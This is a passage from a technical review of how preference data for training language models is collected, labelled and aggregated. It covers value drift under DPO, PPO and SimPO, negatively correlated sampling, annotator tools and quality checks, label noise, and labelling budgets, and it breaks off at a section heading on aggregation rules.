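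These differences match differences between the datasets. Of the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics, 72 percent were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent resembled refusals and 38 percent discussed both sides.

SFT therefore also affects which answers annotators can compare later. If developers sample answers from a policy that usually declines to take sides, annotators will often have to choose between two refusals.

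### Training on ordinary preference pairs

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the small Llama policy on 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model's ratings of quality. They compared PPO, which used a separate reward model, with DPO and SimPO, which don't have one. SimPO resembles DPO but drops the frozen copy of the starting model and compares the average log-probability per token:

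$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer should win. The table shows how each stance drifted in the policy trained on WildChat.

| Algorithm and stance | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
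| PPO, support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| PPO, neutral | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| PPO, opposition | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| DPO, support | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO, neutral | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| DPO, opposition | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| SimPO, support | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| SimPO, neutral | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| SimPO, opposition | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for PPO on abortion, where a drift of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from noise with 50 questions. But it understates the effect on climate change, where PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. On immigration, SimPO's increase of 0.18 is larger than the 0.15 they cite as an effect of SFT on Alpaca.

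Neutrality also fell in all nine comparisons. A likely reason is that UltraFeedback rates more helpful answers higher, and an answer that declines to discuss climate policy is less helpful than one that lists things to do. So preference training can change a model's stances even when nobody chose the pairs for the values they express.

Even so, most of these pairs contain little information about values. Bhatia and colleagues measured the value gap in a pair as the distance between the stance probabilities of its two answers:

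$$\text{gap} = \big\lVert p(\cdot \mid x,y^+) - p(\cdot \mid x,y^-) \big\rVert.$$

Two answers with probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) have a gap of 0.14. The maximum gap, between full support and full opposition, is 1.41. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs of answers on these topics had a very small gap, and the two answers often differed only in style or tone.

### Pairs with opposite stances

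Bhatia and colleagues generated their own pairs to test whether a wider gap would make a difference. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics, and had a Qwen model write one answer supporting the topic and one opposing it. For a question about fighting climate change, for example, one answer lists effective strategies and the other warns about job losses and the cost of living. They then trained one set of policies with the supporting answer labeled as chosen, and another with the labels swapped.

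The table shows how far the chosen stance rose in the Llama policy that had learned from WildChat.

| Topic | PPO, support chosen | DPO, support chosen | SimPO, support chosen | PPO, opposition chosen | DPO, opposition chosen | SimPO, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
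| Climate change | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO changed the policy far more than the other two algorithms did. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the policy already leans towards but moves the policy only partway towards others. The results for abortion and climate change don't fit this account. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, so it can't have been above 0.10 before training. Opposition to climate action rose by 0.57 and became the policy's most common stance, although the policy had started out much more supportive than opposed.

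The differences between the algorithms may also depend on their settings. Bhatia and colleagues followed common practice for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Another learning rate might narrow the differences.

PPO's small effect also depended on the starting policy. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO increased opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 and opposition to climate action by 0.42. The paper prints identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen policies here, so one set is probably an error. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But the penalty doesn't explain why PPO moved the Alpaca policies so much further. PPO can only reward answers that the policy generates. A policy that learned neutrality from WildChat seldom takes a side, so PPO has few opinionated answers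 to reinforce. DPO trains on the answers in each pair, whether or not the policy would have generated them.

The best evidence that the value gap matters comes from comparing the two DPO runs. From the same starting policy, training on UltraFeedback raised support for abortion by 0.07, and training on the new pairs raised it by 0.84. But the two datasets also differ in topic, because every new pair concerns one of the 11 topics and most UltraFeedback pairs don't. Training on pairs with the same prompts, but with both responses taking the same stance, would isolate the effect of the gap.

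### Models agree more than people do

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that drawing answers from several models doesn't widen the gap between the answers much, because different models tend to express the same values.

Researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and picked one of four answers to each. One was the usual answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three by hand: one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced answer.

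Most of the prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and diversity. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged each person's scores. GPT-4o compared 21 language models' own answers with the balanced answer and scored them the same way.

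People's scores varied widely within each of the five countries, but the distributions were similar across countries. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores reflected both secular-rational and self-expression values, compared with only 41 percent of people's scores. The models' answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned toward the same values, but less strongly, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

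The 41 percent figure is less certain than it looks. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the usual Llama answer, which American participants picked 61 percent of the time and Indian participants 35 percent. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so a typical American's position on both rests on five or six choices. With so few, someone choosing at random could easily land far from the middle. Each model's score averages many more prompts, so the models would look more alike than people even if their values varied just as much.

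Without relying on these scores, Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from each model, as a developer would when collecting preferences, and checked which values appeared. On average, only 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30 percent a survival-oriented one, so a person who would have preferred such an answer usually couldn't choose one.

### Asking for different answers

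Developers normally sample each answer independently, so the model writes the second answer without seeing the first. Suppose 4 percent of a model's answers to every prompt express traditional values. The chance that four independent answers include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^4 = 0.15.$$

Using more models doesn't change this much if they all have similarly low rates. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, didn't consistently widen the range of values in the answers either.

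They propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The procedure is simple:

1. The developer gives one model the user's prompt and asks for four answers that "represent diverse values".
2. The model writes all four in a single output, so each later answer can differ from the ones before it.
3. The developer splits the output and shows the answers to annotators as separate options.

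Although the instruction doesn't mention any particular value, such as religion or security, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30 to 53 percent.

Negative correlation alone can't explain this increase. If 4 percent of answers are traditional, spreading them so that no set contains two would raise the share of sets containing a traditional answer to 16 percent. If the rate differs between prompts, the limit is about 22 percent. The instruction must also have made traditional answers much more common, so the annotators are comparing answers that the model could write but usually wouldn't.

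Zhang and colleagues then tested whether policies could learn from these answers. For prompts from PRISM, they prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, negatively correlated samples from the same model, and the original PRISM answers from 21 models. To simulate an annotator who always prefers one of the four values, they had GPT-4o choose the answer to each prompt that expressed that value most strongly.

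For each value, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama policies of 8 and 70 billion parameters with SFT, DPO and GRPO. They also tried putting ten chosen answers in the prompt without training. GRPO took its reward directly from the judge, so none of these experiments tests a separately trained reward model. They measured how often the judge rated the new policy's answers as expressing the value better than the original policy's.

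Policies trained on independent samples won about half the time, no better than chance, even when the samples came from 21 models. Training on negatively correlated samples raised the win rate to about 70 to 90 percent. It improved results for all four values, including secular-rational and self-expression values, which ordinary answers already favor. When almost every answer in a dataset expresses a value, a policy has few contrasting answers to learn from.

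Using the same judge to label the data and grade the policies is reasonable here, because the question was whether a consistent preference could be learned from the candidate answers. But real annotators would probably give a weaker signal than the judge did, because people don't choose on one value alone. A religious user, for example, may prefer a clear secular answer to a clumsy religious one.

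### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, the dataset in which Movva and colleagues found the penalty on sustainability. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. Most conversations continued with prompts the annotators wrote themselves.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
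|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The annotators came from the same five countries as the survey. Because at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, researchers can see whether people disagree about a particular choice. In a dataset with one annotator per prompt, two people may choose differently only because they saw different answers. Annotators also explained 44 percent of their choices, so researchers can sometimes tell whether they cared about the intended difference in values or about something else.

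### How far apart in quality should the answers be?

Answers that differ in values may also differ in quality, which can hide what people value if the difference is large. Suppose one annotator's values add 0.5 to an honest answer's lead over a tactful one, and another annotator's values subtract 0.5. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the first annotator chooses the honest answer 62 percent of the time and the second 38 percent. If the honest answer is also much better written, adding 3 to its lead for both annotators, those figures become 97 and 92 percent. The annotators now make nearly the same choices even though their values differ as much as before.

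In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied differences in quality directly. They had 17 open models answer the same prompts, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score the answers from 0 to 9, and built preference pairs from the scores. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on these pairs with DPO and tested it on instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, code and conversation. No people judged the answers, and none of the tests measured values.

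Pairs of answers whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points worked best. Their average test result was 1.29 points higher than that of pairs that differed by 1 point, and 5.42 points higher than that of pairs that differed by 4 or more. Small differences may reflect noise in the scores, while large ones teach the policy only to avoid obvious mistakes. The quality of both answers mattered even more. Pairs in which the chosen answer scored at least 8 beat those in which it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points, though the score differences were similar in both groups.

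He and colleagues also varied which models wrote the answers. The best pairs combined one answer from the policy with one from another model, and either could be the chosen one. The average on three tests fell from 29.39 to 23.37 when the policy's answer was always the chosen one, and to 15.88 when it was always the rejected one. They suggest that the policy learned to recognize its own style instead of judging quality. A policy could also learn to recognize style instead of values if, for example, one model wrote all the religious answers and another wrote all the secular ones.

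In their experiments, policies did better when the scoring model rated each answer separately than when it compared two at once (43.45 compared with 41.47). Taking the scorer's single most probable rating also worked better than averaging five sampled ratings. Detailed guidelines made the comparisons less useful. In contrast, Liu and colleagues found that their rubrics made a judge more accurate, but they didn't test whether a policy learned more from its judgments.

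Prompts worked best when different models gave answers of similar quality. Selecting prompts this way scored 2.2 points higher than asking language models which prompts were good. Longer conversations helped only slightly, on a test of second replies.

He and colleagues then added these choices one at a time, using 14,000 pairs in each run:

| Training data for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 34.03 |
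| Pairs from side-by-side comparison | 40.37 |
| Pairs from separate scores | 42.15 |
| Adding moderate score differences | 42.60 |
| Adding high-scoring answers | 43.96 |
| Adding a mix of the policy's and other models' answers | 44.61 |
| Adding prompts with similar scores across models | 45.68 |

The last step could make it harder to collect data about values. If every model declines to take sides on a prompt, the answers will have similar scores but also express the same values. A developer who wants to learn about values should look for prompts whose answers are similar in quality but differ in values, which requires measuring quality and values separately.

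### Wide and realistic contrasts

Answers with opposite stances are the easiest to learn from, but few users want either of them. To generate their pairs, Bhatia and colleagues told the Qwen model to show its assigned stance "in every response, whether factual, creative, or advisory". DPO then turned a mostly neutral policy into one that nearly always opposed abortion. Such a clear effect is useful in an experiment, but a developer would rarely want the resulting policy. The single-value training sets mentioned earlier also risk producing a one-sided policy.

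Comparing only opposite answers can also hide a preference for something in between. Suppose annotators choose between telling the brother everything tonight and never telling him. They might all have preferred to ask him first how much he wants to know, but if half choose each answer, the reward model will score the two equally and learn nothing about that third option. The survey by Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by including a balanced answer, and Community Alignment includes an ordinary one.

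Forcing answers to differ can make them artificial. When a model has to find four different values in a question about travel, it may bring up some that are irrelevant to the trip. The penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment probably arose this way. Checking that each value is relevant before showing the answers to annotators would remove some of the artificial pairs.

Realistic pairs are useful because they resemble the answers a reward model will later score. A reward model trained only on answers that strongly support or strongly oppose a position may be unreliable when a policy produces two cautious answers that differ in emphasis. But annotators find narrow differences harder to notice, even with help, and each pair contains less information, so developers need more pairs.

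A sensible mixture would include the policy's usual answers, alternatives that express other values, and some answers in between, all of similar quality. Nobody has yet shown what proportions work best. Bhatia and colleagues compared two sets of pairs, one where most pairs had almost no value gap and one where the gaps were near the maximum. He and colleagues varied the gap in quality instead of values. A direct test would train separate policies on pairs with small, medium and large value gaps, using the same prompts, then measure whether each policy ends up with the stance its annotators wanted or overshoots it.

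## What should annotators be asked, and with what help?

Developers can ask annotators which of two answers is better, how much better it is, or how good each answer is on its own. They could ask any of these questions about the two messages to the brother, where A is complete but blunt and B is gentler but leaves out the visiting hours.

| Question | A possible reply | Training it suits | What it leaves out |
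|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | B | Bradley-Terry or DPO | Whether B is slightly or much better |
| How much better is it? | B is slightly better | Bradley-Terry or DPO with a margin or weight | Whether either message is any good |
| How good is each one? | A: 3, B: 3 | Regression | Small preferences between equally rated answers |

Ratings often miss small preferences between answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had NVIDIA's annotators rate each HelpSteer2 answer, then compare pairs of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

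The preference scale has no zero, because the researchers wanted annotators to look closely for small differences. As with the ratings, they kept the three closest judgments of each pair, then averaged and rounded them. For 22 percent of pairs, the rounded average was zero, for example when two annotators slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second. The researchers excluded these pairs, along with another 10 percent whose three closest judgments were still too far apart. After these steps, agreement, measured by the same weighted kappa as for HelpSteer2, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

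Annotators could not choose zero, so an average near zero always meant that they had disagreed. The filters therefore removed the contested pairs, about a third of the total, including any on which annotators sincerely disagreed.

Pairs that annotators mark as ties are still lost if training ignores them. Annotators for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each, could call a tie and did so about 26 percent of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses MultiPref to study how reward models can learn the strength of preferences, leaves the ties out of both training and testing. Training could instead use ties to teach the reward model to give the two answers similar scores.

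### How strength enters the loss

Let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let $d$ again be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The strength can enter the Bradley-Terry loss as a margin or as a weight:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d - m), \qquad L_{\text{weight}} = -m\log\sigma(d).$$

The margin requires the chosen answer's score to lead by more when the preference is stronger. The weight has the same effect as repeating the pair $m$ times in the training data. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart.

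| Loss | Slightly better, $d=0.8$ | Much better, $d=0.8$ | Slightly better, $d=4$ | Much better, $d=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Margin | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The margin and the weight both push the scores apart strongly when annotators find an answer much better but the reward model scores it only slightly higher. Once the reward model has learned the preference and scores the better answer 4 higher, the margin still pushes the scores apart, while the weight has almost no effect. Using the margin therefore assumes that "much better" corresponds to a particular distance between scores, which the annotators' instructions don't specify.

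Weighting judgments by strength can let a minority opinion prevail when annotators disagree. Suppose one person finds A much better and two find B slightly better. If the developer trains on all three judgments, the weighted loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a 3/5 chance of winning. Some developers may want that, but it also gives more influence to annotators who use the ends of the scale freely. *ResponseRank* can group comparisons by annotator, which avoids treating one person's "clear" preference as equal to another's. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) suggests giving everyone the same budget to spread over their choices and asking what they would pay for the better answer in each.

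### Ratings against preferences on the same answers

Comparisons between regression and Bradley-Terry reward models usually mix up the training method with the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could separate them because they had ratings and preferences for the same prompts and answers. Their regression baseline is the helpfulness model that scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry models learned from 6,766 preference pairs, starting either from the same Llama 3.1 70B or from the finished regression model:

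| Starting point | Ordinary loss | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The helpfulness regression model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The best Bradley-Terry model trained from Llama scored 0.3 points below regression, which is too small a difference on 2,985 questions to favor either format. Ignoring the strength of preferences lowered the score by more, about 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. That fits the results from weighting the loss by preference strength, but not those from adding a margin, which used the same strengths and did no better than the ordinary loss when training started from Llama.

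Using both kinds of annotation worked best. The researchers then raised the combined model's score from 93.7 to 94.1 by moving its weights further in the direction that preference training had moved them. They tried 29 step sizes, so some of the 0.4-point gain may be luck.

Training on the annotators' written explanations did not help. A generative reward model scored 88.1 when it learned to write the explanation before naming the better answer, and 90.0 when it learned only to name the better answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model can infer why an answer is better more effectively than it can learn this from people's free-form explanations. They caution that the dataset is small and that more structured explanations might work better.

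Using the strength of preferences made little difference to policies trained with DPO. On ArenaHard, the ordinary, margin and weighted versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of almost 3 points, while the policy before DPO training scored 55.7. All three versions improved on that policy in the other two tests. The differences between versions are too small to show that modeling strength helps, although Wang and colleagues take the weighted version's slightly better results as support for it.

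Policies trained on the combined reward model did better. PPO reached 58.6 on ArenaHard, and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's score with the scores of three other answers to the same prompt, reached 85.0. Both used the same reward model, so the 26-point difference came from the choice of algorithm. A language model judged the answers, and the REINFORCE policy's were 27 percent longer than the original model's.

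*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* found more support for asking annotators how strong their preferences are. Models trained on this feedback scored higher on preference-based benchmarks, and raters preferred them.

### What happened to the top score

The score of 94.1 put the combined model first among more than 140 reward models on RewardBench on October 1, 2024. Its results depended partly on who had labeled the test. On the hard chat questions, it trailed a model from the company Skywork by 5.7 points. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets labeled by people, but 11 to 19 points apart on those labeled by GPT-4, whose judgments were also in Skywork's training data.

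A smaller model trained on newer data has since outperformed NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ran NVIDIA's model on seven benchmarks. It still scored 93.9 on RewardBench but averaged only 71.6, and on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, it scored 47.8, slightly worse than guessing. Their own 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8. They trained it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million pairs, selected from public datasets with the help of annotators and language models. Cleaner and more plentiful data therefore made up for a much smaller model and a loss that ignores strength of preference.

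NVIDIA continued to collect human judgments for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers more kinds of tasks and more languages. The dataset also supplied pairs for the *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model, whose training ignored how strong the preferences were and so did not use the scoring method that performed best in 2024.

### Help for annotators

An annotator may pick the wrong answer because checking a claim takes too long. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested three levels of help. The same annotators judged three sets of preference pairs matched by task type, objectivity and controversiality. Each training run started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks.

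| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the type of task, its objectivity and controversiality, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for this pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

A language model wrote the notes. Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult models on other questions but had to make the final decision themselves.

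Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 is smaller than that, so it doesn't show that unaided annotators improved the data. The notes added another 0.7 points, which is only weak evidence that they helped, because it barely exceeds the initial difference. The full protocol scored 2.1 points higher than the notes, which is much stronger evidence of an improvement. But the experiment can't separate the effects of search and model assistance, and annotators may also have improved with practice if they used the full protocol last.

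People were better than language models at choosing which new preference pairs to keep. When models alone made the selection, the average score rose by 0.1, while selection by people raised it to 2.3 points above the starting reward model. Giving the models similar pairs that people had already labeled improved their selection by 0.9.

Most of this help suits questions with a right answer, and several of the benchmarks test correctness. An annotator can use a search engine to check whether the treatment named in the message exists, but not to decide whether the brother should hear about it tonight. Guidelines pose a further risk on questions of values. If a model writes a guideline that a good answer respects the brother's independence, annotators who put family duty first may set their own view aside. Annotators would then agree more often, but the reward model would learn the values of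 the guideline's writer. Developers who want to measure annotators' values could give them fact-checking tools but withhold the guideline until the annotators have chosen.

### Random and shared mistakes

Reward models stay surprisingly accurate when some of their training labels are randomly wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30 percent of the pairs in four datasets. Reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy.

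The Bradley-Terry model explains why. Suppose people prefer A with probability $P$, and a share $\epsilon$ of the labels are swapped at random. The probability that a label favors A becomes

$$P' = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon(1-P) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)P.$$

If $P$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, $P'$ is 0.66. A remains the favorite as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With enough data, the reward model therefore ranks the answers correctly, but the difference between their scores shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage as they swapped more labels, with the predicted probabilities gathering around 0.5.

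Smaller differences between reward scores don't affect best-of-N if the ranking stays the same. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores in each group, which largely cancels the change. With PPO and a fixed KL penalty, smaller differences leave the policy closer to its starting point.

Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. The worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, kept 78.9 percent of its peak accuracy. If that peak had been 70 percent, the model's accuracy would have fallen to about 55 percent, close to guessing.

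Mistakes that many annotators share do more harm than random ones, as the Arena votes against refusals showed. Shared mistakes may also come from how developers present the answers. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, but annotators may also favor the answer they read last. Showing the answers in random order turns any such bias into random noise.

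### Quantity, quality and pairing in simulation

Testing many combinations of annotation choices with people would be too expensive. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore used existing reward models as annotators and ran more than 12,000 setups. They varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5 to 38 percent. The simulated annotators made more mistakes on close pairs:

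$$P(\text{correct label}) = \sigma(\beta\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in score and $\beta$ is the annotator's reliability. With a difference of 1, an annotator with $\beta = 1$ is right 73 percent of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ is right 62 percent of the time.

One study compared Bradley-Terry training with a simpler method that ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison. The classifier's output serves as the score. Each reward model picked the best of 500 answers, and the original annotator model graded the pick. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong, and the classifier did better with more errors. The classifier also improved more steadily as the number of labels grew.

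Sun and colleagues found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing two answers to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality. When same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, the reward models were often useless. Pairs drawn at random differed about as little in score as these middle-ranked pairs. When each pair contained the best and worst of ten answers, comparing across prompts was much less necessary.

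A reward model gives each answer a number, so it can compare answers to different prompts, such as a soup recipe and a letter to an estranged brother. People would find this comparison odd, and their choices might mostly reflect which prompt they cared about. Showing annotators answers that differ clearly is more practical, though He and colleagues found that a DPO policy learns little from very large differences in quality. Simulated annotators agree on what a good answer is and err only at random, so these results can't show what happens when people hold different values.

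### Checking annotators' work

Developers can hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested this with 90 people on the research platform Prolific. Each person was asked to choose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both checks right earned a bonus. Half the participants saw checks that included an instruction to select a particular answer, and the rest saw checks that looked like ordinary pairs.

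| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |
| Realistic question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |

The realistic checks separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better than the other type did. But accuracy was measured on only seven other questions per person, so the difference between the two types may be partly chance. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few dozen to a hundred checks in practice, since annotators can learn to recognize a small set.

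One way to choose check questions for annotators is to use the response pairs on which a reward model's predictions are most confident. This works for safety questions with clear answers. For contested questions, it would penalize annotators whose values differ from those reflected in the reward model's training data, and paying a bonus for passing would encourage them to hide their disagreement.

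An expert who reviews annotators' choices faces a similar problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The probability of agreeing with an expert is then

$$P(\text{agrees with expert}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2},$$

where $c$ measures how closely the expert's preferences match those of careful annotators. On pairs where reasonable people differ, $c$ is small. If it is 0.2, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 60 percent of the time and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 58 percent of the time. Telling them apart takes a great many pairs. Even under ideal conditions, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined. An expert with time for that could label the data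 instead.

They propose showing annotators some pairs twice. If careful annotators change their minds only rarely, the probability of giving the same answer again is

$$P(\text{agrees with self}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is small. With $\delta = 0.1$, the careful annotator repeats the choice 95 percent of the time and the other one 86 percent of the time, a difference that shows up after far fewer pairs.

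For data about values, showing annotators the same comparison twice is the better check, because it doesn't require them to agree with anyone else. Someone who always puts family duty first will pass, but so will someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it, since the method assumes that careless annotators guess at random. Swapping the order of the answers the second time would at least catch people who always pick the answer on the same side.

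### More pairs, more labels or better labels

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.67 for one human preference label, about 600 times the $0.0011 that a GPT-4o label cost in the study. For $10,000, a developer could buy one human label for each of about 15,000 pairs, or three for each of 5,000.

If mistakes are random and new pairs cost nothing to generate, labeling more pairs is the better use of money. When the reward model gives each response in a pair an even chance of being preferred, the information in a label is proportional to $(1-2\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance that the label is wrong. Suppose a single annotator is wrong 25 percent of the time, and search tools cut this to 10 percent but double the cost of a label. The table compares three ways to spend the cost of three labels made without search tools.

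| Purchase | Chance of a wrong label | Total information |
|---|---|---|
| One label on each of three pairs | 25% | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 |
| The majority of three labels on one pair | 16% | 1 × 0.47 = 0.47 |
| Tool-assisted labels on 1.5 pairs | 10% | 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96 |

With these figures, tools are worth buying if they multiply the cost of a label by less than about 2.6. The error rates are invented, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues report their gains in benchmark points, so their results can't be converted directly into this table. Their experiment does suggest that better-equipped annotators should get a larger share of the budget than they would if it were based only on the number of labels they produce.

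More pairs help less when the labels contain shared mistakes or concern the wrong subject. Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs, and the resulting reward model was no better than their first. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better on RewardBench than those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Developers can also choose more carefully which pairs to label. In the Skywork pipeline, the researchers looked up unlabeled pairs similar to each human-labeled pair. They took eight if the reward model had ranked the human-labeled pair wrongly. If it had ranked the pair correctly, they took fewer as its predicted probability for the correct answer rose, and only one at a probability of 0.9. Language models then labeled the new pairs, guided by the human examples.

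*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes another way to get more from a small set of labels. It trains a simple classifier (a probe) on 500 labeled pairs from HH-RLHF, then uses it to label the remaining pairs for DPO. Training directly on the original labels gave a better policy only once there were between 1,000 and 2,500 of them, so in this test 500 labels with a probe were at least as useful as 1,000 without one. However, a probe would also spread any mistake that the 500 labels share.

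*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) recommends putting more effort into each comparison when human labels are scarce, by having annotators pick the best of several answers. A knockout tournament among $N$ answers takes $N-1$ comparisons, so eight answers take seven. The paper claims that it takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, rounded up, which would be three for eight answers, but that is the number of rounds. Annotators may still be able to pick the best of eight pictures quickly, but reading eight long answers about a family dispute takes a while.

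None of these studies uses real annotators to compare more pairs, repeated labels and better tools at equal cost. The calculation above also ignores that, for values, a developer with only one label per pair can't tell whether an unexpected choice was a mistake or a view that many people share. Having several people label even a few hundred of the most contested pairs would show which it was, and the developer could spend the rest of the budget on single labels.

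## Whose judgments should count when annotators disagree?

When several people judge the same pair of answers, the developer needs an aggregation rule to turn their judgments into training labels. Suppose ten annotators compare the two messages to the brother and six prefer A. If the reward model trains on all ten votes, A's lead over B, $d$, settles at $\ln(6/4)$, or about 0.41.

If the developer keeps only the majority label, a six-to-four vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(d)$, which keeps falling as the reward gap $d$ grows. Training on this pair would therefore keep widening the gap unless other pairs counteracted it or training stopped early.

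The policy may not reflect the annotators' split even if the reward model learns the correct gap. Best-of-N picks A whether its lead is 0.41 or 4. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A instead of B by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is A's lead in reward. If the starting model writes both messages equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy ends up writing A about 58 times as often as B, because $(6/4)^{10} \approx 58$. DPO trained on all ten votes has the same optimum. With the same starting model, the policy would reproduce the six-to-four vote only if $\beta$ were 1.

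### Five aggregation rules on the same ratings

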